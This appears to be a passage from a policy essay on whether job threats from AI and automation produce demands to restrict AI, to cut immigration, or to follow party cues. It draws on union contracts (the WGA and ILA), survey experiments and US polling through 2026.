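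Workers can also test AI on their own work. A screenwriter can ask a chatbot for a scene and compare it with her own, whereas she could only guess how more immigrant writers would affect her fees. She can't know from a good scene whether studios will stop hiring writers, but it gives her a reason to think about her own position before anyone asks her in a survey.

The last difference is what happens to an interest once people recognise it. Malhotra and colleagues expected the economic side of the immigration debate to play out mainly among interest groups, with cultural concerns shaping opinion in the wider public. If that is also true of AI, polls will understate the role of self-interest, because a union can get what it wants without the support of most voters if an employer signs a contract or, failing that, a legislature passes a law.

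### The Hollywood writers

Hollywood's screenwriters were among the first workers to win limits on generative AI. Before its 2023 strike, their union, the Writers Guild of America, proposed that companies should not use AI to write or rewrite writers' material. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about new technology instead, as VICE reported. The writers struck for nearly five months, and 99% then voted for a new contract, according to Michigan Public (2023).

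WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for guild members, explains that the contract lets studios use AI but protects writers, mainly through rules on pay and credit. Under these rules, AI does not count as a writer, and its output does not count as literary material. If a studio generates a screenplay with a chatbot and hires someone to improve it, it must pay her as the first writer instead of paying the lower fee for a rewrite, so using the software saves it much less. Companies must also tell writers when material they are given contains AI-generated text, and cannot require writers to use AI.

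The protections survived the next round of bargaining but grew only a little. The new contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, requires companies to notify the guild if they license scripts for training commercial AI systems. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. According to the WGA's summary of the contract, a key focus of the talks was the health fund, which rising medical costs and a shortage of work had strained. About 90% of voters approved the deal, but only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*. Lower turnout is unsurprising without a strike to end, but little in the 2026 talks suggests that writers' main demand was to stop AI.

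Actors won a different kind of limit in 2026. Their new contract requires producers who want to use an AI-generated performer to show that the performer brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital copy of one. Union leaders expect this to keep such performers rare (Fortune, 2026). But the contract doesn't define the phrase (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*), so the limit's strength will depend on the outcome of later disputes.

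The writers' guild has also taken its case to legislators and courts. Its western branch endorsed federal bills in 2024 and 2026 that would require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on and support labels for AI-generated content. In October 2026, it joined briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. These campaigns would affect companies well beyond Hollywood, but they are about writers' property and income, not about slowing AI down in general.

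### The dockworkers

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts pushed harder, though their fight is mostly over automated cranes and vehicles and began long before chatbots. In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days. On the picket line, their president, Harold Daggett, demanded "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation" (Fortune, 2024). The employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, but left automation for later talks. Those talks broke down in November, and the two sides reached a deal only in January 2025, shortly before a second strike was due to begin.

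Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a compromise between dockworkers and employers at East and Gulf coast ports. Employers may not install equipment that is "devoid of human interaction", which rules out driverless trucks and cranes like those at one terminal in Long Beach, California, where a different union represents the workers. New technology needs the union's agreement, and disputes go to arbitration. But employers can keep adding semi-automated cranes, which move containers part of the way without an operator, if they create one job for each crane. One worker can supervise several such cranes by video, so the rule replaces only some of the lost work. In New Jersey, the added jobs are in maintenance. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that nearly 99% of voting members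 approved the contract, which covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports.

The union soon had trouble enforcing its contract. In August 2025, it sued the Virginia Port Authority, alleging that the authority's terminal operator had installed automated cranes in Norfolk without the consultation the contract required. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026, mainly on technical grounds that leave the union free to sue again, according to Chirls in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*. At a conference of dockworkers' unions in Lisbon in November 2025, Daggett also threatened a global strike of three to four weeks against any company that brought "job-killing automation" to an allied union's port, according to the ILA.

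Both unions won binding rules for a small workforce without first having to win over the public. Their bargaining power probably mattered as much as their exposure to automation, since a few thousand writers can halt television production and 24,000 dockworkers can close half a country's ports. A bookkeeper at a small firm may be just as exposed to AI, but she has no union and nothing comparable to shut down. If most exposed workers are in her position, self-interest will produce strong protections in a few occupations and little elsewhere, unless the workers without bargaining power turn to politics.

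### Exposed workers may expect to gain

Anyone who holds this position also has to account for workers who think AI will help them. An American programmer gains nothing when a foreign programmer takes her job. A coding assistant might replace her, but it might also let her finish more work and charge more for it.

Union contracts already reflect this. Hollywood writers may choose to use AI if the company consents. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reports that the directors' union won an employer-funded AI training programme in the contract it ratified in June 2026. Dockworkers have shared in the gains from an earlier technology since 1960, when they negotiated a "container royalty" on each ton of cargo to make up for the jobs that shipping containers would eliminate. Their 2025 deal removed a cap on these payments. Labor Notes expects the change to bring each worker at the busiest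 ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year. Workers who share in the gains from a technology have a reason to bargain over it instead of trying to keep it out.

Suppose a translator thinks AI will cost her $40,000 a year with probability *p*, and will otherwise raise her income by $5,000. If she cares only about money, she should want AI restricted when *p* × 40,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 5,000, that is, when *p* is above about 11%. A translator who puts the risk at 20% should favour restrictions, and a colleague who puts it at 5% should oppose them. Both are following their self-interest, though they have the same occupational exposure.

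A survey that found no link between occupational exposure and support for restrictions would therefore not refute the position, because the views of hopeful and fearful workers could cancel out. But defenders of the position can rely on this explanation only if they measure the losses and gains workers expect from AI and show that those expectations predict which workers want it restricted.

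## The case that anger over automation turns on immigrants and foreign workers

People who feel harmed by AI might demand less immigration or higher tariffs instead of restrictions on AI. If so, AI will add to the existing opposition to immigration and trade without prompting a comparable movement against AI, and a government could face an angry public but little pressure to regulate AI. The first two positions disagree about who will oppose AI, but both assume that people who feel harmed by it will want it restricted.

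### How blame could move from machines to foreigners

A warehouse that installs sorting machines might dismiss nobody but hire fewer people and cut overtime. A packer there notices that his pay has stalled and his job feels less secure. He doesn't suspect the machines, which make his shifts easier. But he often hears politicians say that foreigners are taking jobs, and several of his colleagues are immigrants. He blames immigration and votes for a party that promises to cut it. This is misattribution. The packer has an economic grievance and is pursuing his own interest, but he is wrong about the cause, and the policy he wants would leave the machines in place.

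*Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) credits the political scientist Nicole Wu with the pioneering work on the idea that anger over automation turns on immigrants and foreign workers. Wu argues that most people like technology and rarely think of automation as a problem. In the 2016 American National Election Study, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Politicians also directed attention elsewhere. *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) reports that by April 2020, Donald Trump had used "automation", "robot" or "technology" in 29 tweets and "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528. Promising a wall or a tariff is also easier than persuading voters that they would be better off without technologies such as cash machines.

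People can also turn their anger on immigrants even when they know that machines threaten their jobs. Workers who like technology, or think nobody can stop it, may try to protect their wages by keeping out foreign competitors. This is substitution, because they have identified the cause correctly but prefer a remedy aimed at someone else. Worry about machines may also make people feel threatened in general, and so more hostile to outsiders. Publicity about AI should reduce misattribution, but it need not reduce substitution or this general sense of threat.

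### Workers in jobs that machines could take

Wu used the 2016 election study to test whether workers at risk from automation misdirect their blame toward immigrants and foreign workers. Wu assigned 2,652 respondents to detailed occupations based on how they described their work. Each occupation had a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that computers would take it over in the coming decades, based on estimates by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Workers at higher risk were significantly more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. This held after Wu controlled for education, income, party, nationalism and ethnocentrism (the tendency to rate one's own ethnic group above others). Risk did not clearly predict opposition to offshoring (moving jobs abroad), but 70% of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it, which left little variation to explain.

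These workers may have been right to blame trade, because some jobs that are easy to automate also face competition from imports. Wu therefore repeated the analysis for people whose work has little to do with trade, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The associations were at least as large. This answers the objection better for trade than for immigration, because immigrants can still compete for some of these jobs, such as restaurant work.

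Workers in occupations that were already heavily automated, by contrast, were no more hostile to immigration than other workers and were more favourable to trade. Wu suggests that people who kept their jobs through earlier waves of automation may have gained from it. But among people who were unemployed or had left the labour force, those from more automated occupations were more opposed to both trade and immigration.

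Wu's data could not show what people blamed for their insecurity. Buzzelli came closer by using a survey in which respondents separately rated their worry about technology, globalisation and migration on a 10-point scale. The polling company Ipsos conducted the survey in the second half of 2020, and Buzzelli analysed responses from about 15,000 workers in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The table gives the difference in worry associated with three measures of risk, other things being equal. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

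| | Technological change | Globalisation | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation more routine, and so easier to automate (by one standard deviation) | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.18* |
| Region more exposed to industrial robots (by one standard deviation) | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.20* |
| Worker feels insecure in their job | +1.10* | +0.96* | +0.57* |

People whose occupation or region was more exposed to automation worried more about migrants but not more about technology, as we would expect if they were misattributing the effects of automation to migrants. The differences are small, though. By comparison, far-right respondents scored 3.6 points higher on worry about migration than those at the left end of the scale.

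Job insecurity, which Buzzelli included only as a control, complicates this case. Workers who felt insecure worried more about everything, but the increase was about twice as large for technology as for migration. People who consciously feared for their jobs therefore did recognize machines as a threat. Misattribution may be more common among exposed workers who expect to keep their jobs but feel that they are not getting ahead.

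That would fit Buzzelli's own explanation, which is about status. Few workers in routine jobs lose them to machines. Most stay in occupations that no longer offer a way up. Buzzelli argues that this loss of status makes them hostile to lower-status groups, including migrants. The survey did not measure status, so Buzzelli instead tested a rival explanation, that machines might push workers into low-skilled jobs where they would compete with migrants. In that case, their fear would be justified.

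If competition explained the link between routine work and worry about migration, the link should be strongest among economically vulnerable people. It was about the same for workers on low incomes (0.16) as for everyone else (0.17), and Buzzelli concludes that competition is an unlikely explanation. However, the link was stronger for workers on temporary or other insecure contracts (0.27) than for those with permanent ones (0.15), which fits the competition explanation, though chance could account for the gap. The survey question also covered worry "for yourself and/or your country", so the answers cannot separate personal concern from concern for the country.

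### People who already worry about machines

*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) starts with people's worries about automation instead of their occupations. It reports 12 studies with a total of 31,581 people. Seven used existing American and European data from 1986 to 2017 and found that people more concerned about automation had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. Four more, some of them experimental, linked concern about automation to support for restrictive immigration policies. In the last study, an experiment about layoffs, automation led participants to discriminate more against immigrants.

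Gamez-Djokic and Waytz also examined why the two attitudes go together. People concerned about automation saw immigrants as more of a realistic threat and more of a symbolic one, and both perceptions helped to account for their support for restrictions. Researchers call this mediation. In its simplest form, they estimate it as a product:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much perceived threat rises with concern about automation, and *b* is how much support for restrictions rises with perceived threat. Their product shows a causal path only if concern about automation comes before the other two. A person who dislikes all change would score high on all three measures, even if automation had no effect on their view of immigrants.

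The role of symbolic threat is surprising because a sorting machine does not endanger anyone's language or customs. If the causal interpretation is right, worry about machines can lead people to worry that immigrants are changing the national way of life, and a survey about immigration would record only the cultural concern. However, these people were aware of automation and worried about it, so this is not misattribution.

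A decade of national surveys had found that Americans liked technology even though they worried about losing jobs to it. Wu (2023) argues in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, based on a survey experiment, that people respond to this threat by supporting policies against outgroups, such as foreigners, instead of restricting the technology. They believe these policies could improve wages and job prospects at home.

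Other experiments found no such reaction. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, told people about potential job losses from automation. Participants saw evidence that automation was a much bigger risk to jobs than immigration or trade, but their views on both stayed the same. The information should have softened their views on immigration if they had opposed it because they misunderstood the cause of job losses, or hardened them if alarm about machines breeds hostility to outsiders. The two effects might have cancelled out, or a single message may have been too weak to compete with years of political argument. Zhang instead concluded that economic anxiety may not be the main reason for right-wing populism.

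### Why economic nationalists might spare automation

Chaudoin and Mangini explain the focus on foreigners without assuming that voters are ignorant. In their theory, many voters are economic nationalists, who want their country to be self-sufficient and so prefer fewer imports and more exports. When a company moves a factory abroad, it puts people out of work and makes the country more dependent on imports. A tariff addresses both problems. When a company replaces workers with American software, it puts people out of work but strengthens an industry in which the United States leads. Limits on automation would protect the workers but hurt that industry.

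An economic nationalist in the United States should therefore want tariffs in response to offshoring but unemployment benefits in response to automation. This would also explain why populist politicians campaign against trade, since their supporters agree about imports but have mixed feelings about automation.

The theory predicts how people will divide their support between remedies, not how much help they will want in total. Suppose a respondent rates her agreement with higher unemployment benefits at 70 out of 100, with tariffs at 60 and with limits on automation at 50. Benefits then make up 70 ÷ (70 + 60 + 50), or about 39%, of her total support. That share should be higher when the layoffs come from American automation than when they come from offshoring.

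Chaudoin and Mangini tested this with 3,154 Americans on 23–24 September and 28–29 October 2020. Each respondent read an invented news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. The researchers randomly varied whether the company was moving the jobs (abroad or to another American state) or automating them (with technology from American or foreign companies). All respondents then rated the same three remedies.

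Offshoring raised total agreement by about 10 points out of a possible 300, compared with moving the jobs to another state. Automation did not raise it, whether the technology was American or foreign. Offshoring also increased the share for tariffs and reduced the share for unemployment benefits. American automation had the opposite effect, moving support towards benefits and away from regulation. When the technology was foreign, respondents gave more weight to limiting automation. The experiment may understate these differences, because only 63% of respondents correctly identified the cause of the layoffs at the end of the survey.

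The results fit poorly with the claim that people blame immigrants and foreign workers for harm caused by automation. Respondents who read about automation did not put significantly more weight on tariffs, so they seem to have matched the remedy to the cause once they knew it. But they learned the cause from the study, whereas workers in real life often have to guess it, and the study did not include immigration limits as a remedy.

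For AI, the theory implies that hostility will depend on where the technology comes from. Chaudoin and Mangini predict that an influx of foreign automation, for example from China, could lead American economic nationalists to demand limits on all automation, foreign and domestic. By the same logic, economic nationalists in countries that import most of their AI should already be more willing to limit it than those in the United States.

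### Machines and foreign workers compared directly

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, compared reactions to layoffs with three different causes. Between 9 December 2021 and 7 January 2022, they asked 3,505 Americans to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees. They randomly varied the reason, telling each respondent that the company was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology or going bankrupt. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that political leaders should prevent such layoffs.

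Compared with bankruptcy, automation raised agreement by 0.85 points and offshoring by 1.42. People were therefore readier to demand action from politicians when jobs were lost to automation than to bankruptcy, and readier still when the jobs went abroad.

Baccini and colleagues also asked what kind of politician would be best at preventing the layoffs. Some options described authoritarian traits, such as not feeling "constrained by the rules" or understanding that change sometimes requires force. Compared with bankruptcy, offshoring raised approval of these traits by 0.23 points, while automation had no significant effect. Neither cause increased the appeal of political outsiders or of politicians who listen to the people.

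McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) publicised the result about authoritarian leaders. The same experiment found that people see automation layoffs as political. The two results are compatible because respondents wanted politicians to act on automation but did not think this required a leader who breaks rules. The headline overstates the effect. Respondents rated types of politician rather than voting, and their average approval of authoritarian traits was 5.23 after offshoring, 5.06 after automation and 5.01 after bankruptcy.

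An earlier version of the paper, *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, argued that offshoring has this effect and automation does not because offshoring benefits a group people can resent, foreign workers, while robots are not a group. In its analysis of election surveys from 1996 to 2016, white Americans in counties with many layoffs held more populist attitudes if their jobs could move abroad and less populist ones if their jobs could be automated. The published version treats group identity as only one of several possible explanations, and reports that respondents' race made little difference to their demand for radical political action.

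Most of this research concerns industrial robots or automation in general, but *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2025) compares offshoring with generative AI. It reports a conjoint experiment with 6,000 Americans and Canadians that varied the effects on jobs and prices. Respondents, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. Changes in prices mattered to them at least as much as changes in employment.

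This supports the idea that people resent foreign competition more than machines, even when the machine is a chatbot. It also shows that their tolerance of machines has a limit. Magistro and colleagues write in their essay on AI and immigration that people seem to expect technology to bring economic benefits, and that support for AI fell when it came with job losses. An AI system that cut jobs without making anything cheaper might lose much of its advantage over offshoring in public support. A journal had conditionally accepted the paper by December 2024, so the fieldwork is at least two years old.

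Harm from automation may also produce no demands at all. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) studied turnout in American federal elections from 2000 to 2016. Robots and import competition reduced incomes by similar amounts, but turnout fell only in the counties more exposed to robots. In a survey experiment, they traced the difference to beliefs about whether government intervention would work. People may think politicians should prevent automation layoffs, as Baccini and colleagues found, but doubt that they can.

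Voters who do take part may move to the right. The World's *The Italian job* (2022) describes research in which exposure to automation raised the probability of voting for a radical-right party by 2.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 4.8%. Such parties nearly always oppose immigration, but people also vote for them for other reasons, so the result does not show that these voters blamed immigrants for the effects of automation.

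### Proposals to use machines instead of immigrants

In a 97-page immigration plan in October 2024, the Parti Québécois, which wants Quebec to be independent, proposed replacing temporary foreign workers with robots. The party cited pressure on housing and the protection of the French language, according to Global News. The plan would cut the number of these workers from 270,000 to 40,000 and use a special fund to pay for automation in sectors short of staff, such as manufacturing and retail. The party's leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, held up Japan and China as models, the Canadian radio station CKOM reported.

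Critics doubted that the machines could do the work. Rob Glew, who studies operations management at McGill, pointed out that Quebec's worst labour shortages were in sectors that are hard to automate, such as health care and early childhood education (McGill University's *PQ plan to replace immigrants with robots won’t address key labour market*, 2024).

In the 2026 election, the party promised to cut permanent immigration from 45,000 people a year to 35,000 while protecting sectors that depend on temporary workers. According to another station, CJME, St-Pierre Plamondon denied blaming immigrants for strained public services and said he blamed the provincial and federal governments. The party won on 5 October and formed a minority government (Gigon, 2026, *Nouveau gouvernement au Québec*).

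By December, employers in several parts of the province feared losing foreign workers they were struggling to replace. They asked the government to let those who already had jobs stay (Nadeau, *Immigration au Québec*, 2026). The government tried to reassure them, but labour shortages were far from over, especially outside the big cities (Morin, *Seuils d’immigration*, 2026). These employers, at least, could not yet readily replace foreign workers with machines.

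The Quebec plan is closer to the economic nationalism that Chaudoin and Mangini describe, with automation as a way for a nation to rely less on outsiders. It is not a case of misattribution, because the party did not blame immigrants for jobs that machines had taken. The party's victory shows that a party can win office while promising both less immigration and more automation, but not that voters wanted the automation, since they were choosing a government rather than voting on one policy.

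### What generative AI changes

Most of the evidence for this position is old. Wu's analysis of trade and immigration attitudes uses data from 2016, Buzzelli's survey dates from 2020, and Baccini and colleagues finished theirs in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. The argument depends on people blaming the wrong cause because they don't recognise that automation is behind their trouble. In 2016, hardly anyone named automation as a national problem. By September 2026, most American adults thought AI was moving too fast, according to AP-NORC. The two questions are too different for a direct comparison, but people who worry about AI have less reason to blame someone else, and many now blame AI and the companies that make it.

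Workers with direct experience of automation also blame the technology. Hollywood's writers struck partly over AI, and dockworkers struck over automated cranes. Both unions could explain the threat without blaming foreigners. Even before ChatGPT, Americans in the layoffs experiment wanted politicians to prevent job losses from new technology.

Substitution could continue despite this change. A programmer who knows that AI is taking over her work may still campaign for fewer H-1B visas because she thinks Congress can cut visas but can't stop AI. A general sense of threat could also persist, since participants in Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's research were already concerned about automation.

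Earlier machines mostly replaced routine work in factories and offices, but generative AI also threatens educated workers, who may be less inclined to turn against immigrants. Buzzelli found a link between routine work and worry about migration among workers with more than a basic education. However, that group includes many clerks and technicians, so the finding is a poor guide to how professionals such as lawyers will react.

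A new survey could test the position by estimating two models for the same people:

support for immigration limits = α₁ + β₁ × occupational exposure to AI + controls

support for AI restrictions = α₂ + β₂ × occupational exposure to AI + controls

If anger over AI is mostly directed at immigrants, β₁ should be positive and larger than β₂. Buzzelli found this pattern for routine work, but in people's worries rather than their support for policies. A small β₂ alone would not show that anger had shifted to immigrants, because the answers of hopeful and fearful workers could cancel out. Researchers would also need to check whether fearful workers want limits on AI, immigration or both.

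If they want both, AI would increase opposition to immigration and still face opposition itself. That would contradict the claim that people blame foreigners instead of AI, and it would help a politician who wanted to campaign against both AI and immigration, as Joe Allen already does.

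## The case that parties and campaigns will decide

A bookkeeper who fears that AI will take her job could want a ban on accounting software, a retraining course, fewer immigrants or nothing from the government. On this view, parties and campaigns largely determine which of these she demands. The first three positions explain opposition to AI by what threatens people or whom they blame, while this one explains it by how politicians use public worry. The same worry could then lead to strict limits on AI in one country and none in another, and a party's supporters could favour limits today and oppose them a few years later.

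### How party cues work

A party cue lets voters take a side without studying the issue. If the bookkeeper hears that her party's leader opposes an AI bill, she may assume that he shares her values and knows more about the bill than she does, or she may want to side with her party. A leader's enthusiasm for AI can also put off people who dislike him.

Cues should matter most when people know little about an issue, and most people know little about AI. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy from 10 October to 4 November 2024. They asked how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, offered three possible answers and paid for correct ones, but only 24% of a group of 3,304 knew that chatbots rely on prediction.

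Researchers can measure a cue's effect with an experiment. They might describe a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, and tell a randomly chosen half of Republican respondents that Donald Trump opposes it. Then:

cue effect = support among those told − support among those not told

Without random assignment, agreement between leaders and supporters is hard to interpret, because leaders also follow their voters and some voters switch to a party that already agrees with them.

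### How immigration came to divide American parties

In the 1980s, immigration split both main American parties. Many Republicans were close to employers who wanted workers, and many Democrats to unions that feared for wages. In 1986, Ronald Reagan signed a law that gave legal status to millions of unauthorised immigrants and penalised employers who knowingly hired unauthorised workers. Members of both parties voted for and against it. As late as 2006, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama, then Democratic senators, voted for hundreds of miles of fencing on the Mexican border.

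By then the parties had begun to diverge on immigration. In 1994, California's Republican governor, Pete Wilson, won re-election while campaigning for a ballot measure to deny public services to unauthorised immigrants. In 2000, the country's main union federation, the AFL-CIO, gave up its support for penalties on employers who hired unauthorised immigrants and called for those immigrants to receive legal status. In 2013, 14 Republican senators helped Democrats pass a bill with a path to citizenship, but Republican leaders in the House of Representatives never put it to a vote. Two years later, Trump made hostility to immigration the centre of his first presidential campaign.

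The public divided too. In the mid-1990s, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers when pollsters asked whether immigrants strengthened the country. By the late 2010s, Democrats were about twice as likely to say they did. Competition for jobs can't easily explain why one party's supporters became so much more favourable than the other's.

*Artificial Debates* attributes such changes to politicians. It argues that issues like abortion and immigration could stir people because they were emotional and affected everyone's life, but that none became mainstream until political actors saw an opportunity. This argument fits Hopkins's finding that local growth in immigration hardened opinion only when the issue was prominent in national politics. But some voters chose their party because of its position on immigration, so leaders did not cause all of the division.

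### Four sets of beliefs about AI

Politicians can use worry about AI only if people have some idea of whom it will help and hurt. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026), Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's effects on workers, companies and consumers, such as whether it would replace workers or complement their skills, and whether it would raise or lower prices. The survey dates from November 2023 (Magistro, *Mapping the Mindsets*, 2026), so it describes opinion a year after ChatGPT's release rather than now.

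The researchers sorted respondents with latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who tend to give the same combination of answers. It assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden types, and that people of the same type have the same chance of giving each answer. For two questions, the model is:

P(answers 1 and 2) = Σₖ πₖ × P(answer 1 | type k) × P(answer 2 | type k)

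Here πₖ is the share of the population in type *k*, and Σₖ means adding over all types. A computer finds the shares and probabilities that best fit everyone's answers, then works out which type each respondent probably belongs to.

Suppose there are two types, each with half the population. Among the first type, 80% expect AI to replace workers and 70% expect it to lower wages. Among the second, the figures are 20% and 30%. The probability that a respondent belongs to the first type and expects both is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28. For the second type, it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03. The chance that a respondent who expects both belongs to the first type is therefore 0.28 ÷ 0.31, or about 90%. Researchers choose the number of types partly by comparing how well different numbers fit the data, so the types are a convenient summary of opinion, not groups that people know they belong to.

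Borwein and Magistro's team settled on four:

| Type | What they believe about AI | What they tend to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | It will replace workers and make them worse off. | Automation taxes, heavy AI regulation and limits on immigration |
| Complementers | It will make workers more productive and create jobs. | Retraining, education and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to worse-paid jobs |
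| Sceptics | They doubt that it will have the effects people predict. | No distinctive policies reported |
| Uncertains | They don't know what it will do. | No distinctive policies reported |

In their essay on AI and immigration, Magistro and colleagues report slightly more substituters than complementers. Substituters were more likely to support policies that delay job losses, while complementers preferred to help workers adapt. But the two groups differed more in emphasis than in their first choice. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, an article on the same research project, reports that retraining was the most popular response among supporters of every party, followed by more regulation.

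The substituters were more likely to support limits on both immigration and AI, which also weakens the claim that people angry about automation direct their anger at foreigners instead of machines.

In the United States, substituters leaned Republican and complementers leaned Democratic. Magistro and colleagues warned in December 2024 that AI could become as divisive as trade and immigration, with Republicans as the more hostile party. Trump has since returned to office and embraced AI.

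### Have the parties changed sides?

The best evidence comes from a Pew Research Center question, repeated since 2021, about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Anderson and Bishop (2025) compared the parties' answers over time in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Newer polls, including one published by Axios (2026) in May and AP-NORC's September survey, covered other topics.

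| Survey | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI | 46% | 59% |
| Anderson and Bishop, 9–15 June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| Axios, published 19 May 2026 | Expect AI to harm their own career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

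In 2023, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI, but by June 2025 that gap had disappeared. Concern fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, so the national figure barely changed, going from 52% to 50%. It was 52% again on 22–28 June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. News about AI alone would not normally reassure Republicans and alarm Democrats at the same time.

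Trump's support for AI is one plausible reason. Axios suggests that it may have reassured some Republicans. Among Republicans, 44% said they had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. But Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so other causes were also at work. Some of the Democrats' worry could be self-interest. Young adults, who lean Democratic, have become more worried, and Brookings cites research by Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis that found Democrats were more likely than others to use AI and to work in jobs exposed to it.

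The 2023 survey question was about what AI would do to workers and the economy, while the September 2026 question was about the speed of its development, so comparing the answers can't show that the parties have swapped places. A Democrat may think that AI makes workers more productive but that companies are building data centres too fast for the environment. A Republican may expect AI to replace workers but want the United States to build it quickly to stay ahead of China. Some respondents may also answer "too fast" because they disapprove of a president who wants to go faster.

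The samples also differ, since the earlier one included Canadians. The polls show only that Democrats were less concerned about AI than Republicans in 2023, about equally concerned by mid-2025, and much more critical of its pace by September 2026. It is unknown whether Republicans are still more likely than Democrats to think that AI replaces workers. Magistro plans to find out by surveying 2,000 Americans in each of four waves over 18 months, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. She describes attitudes to AI as "very malleable".

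Party loyalty shows more clearly in whom people trust to regulate AI. On 24–30 March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats were still more sceptical than Republicans of the American government's ability in a survey on 17–23 February 2026. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* presents this as a change from earlier years. Democrats could therefore want strict limits in principle but distrust those a Republican administration would write.

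On other questions the parties hardly differ. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats saw at least some risk to society from AI. That measure combines mild and severe worry, so the parties could still differ in how worried they are. But AP-NORC also found that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. The parties differed on whether limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries should be government priorities.

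Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said they could trust neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. On the view that parties will decide, a party or campaign with a convincing offer could still win over much of the public.

### What happens when politicians take up the issue

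Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, tested nine versions of such an offer. In ten countries, they showed each respondent an excerpt from a candidate's speech promising to protect workers. They randomly varied whether the threat was offshoring, automation and AI, or changing consumer demand. Some versions contained only the promise, some added populist language, which sets ordinary people against an elite, and some added both populist and ethno-nationalist language, which treats the nation as belonging to one ethnic group.

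Support for protecting workers was lower when the threat was technology than when it was offshoring or changing demand. A candidate who campaigns against AI may therefore start at a disadvantage to one who campaigns against imports. But all three kinds of rhetoric appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology, so candidates did not need to attack outsiders to reach them. Fewer people had reason to feel vulnerable when the fieldwork was done, before 2025, so the disadvantage may have shrunk since.

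Battiston and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the idea that politicians can turn worry into action. They surveyed 11,418 people across their three countries and randomly assigned most of them to read one of three statements by an invented politician, while a control group read nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

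Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign, each matching one of the statements, or decline to sign any. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change each statement produced, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
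|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

So the statements changed what people wanted from government, but none made people more willing to act. The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing, mostly those who had no clear opinion of AI beforehand. The statements also tended to weaken existing beliefs. Pessimists moved when they read the optimistic statement, and optimists when they read the pessimistic one. Among those still willing to sign, the optimistic and balanced statements raised the share choosing the balanced petition by 3.9 and 6.1 points respectively, and in this sense reduced polarisation.

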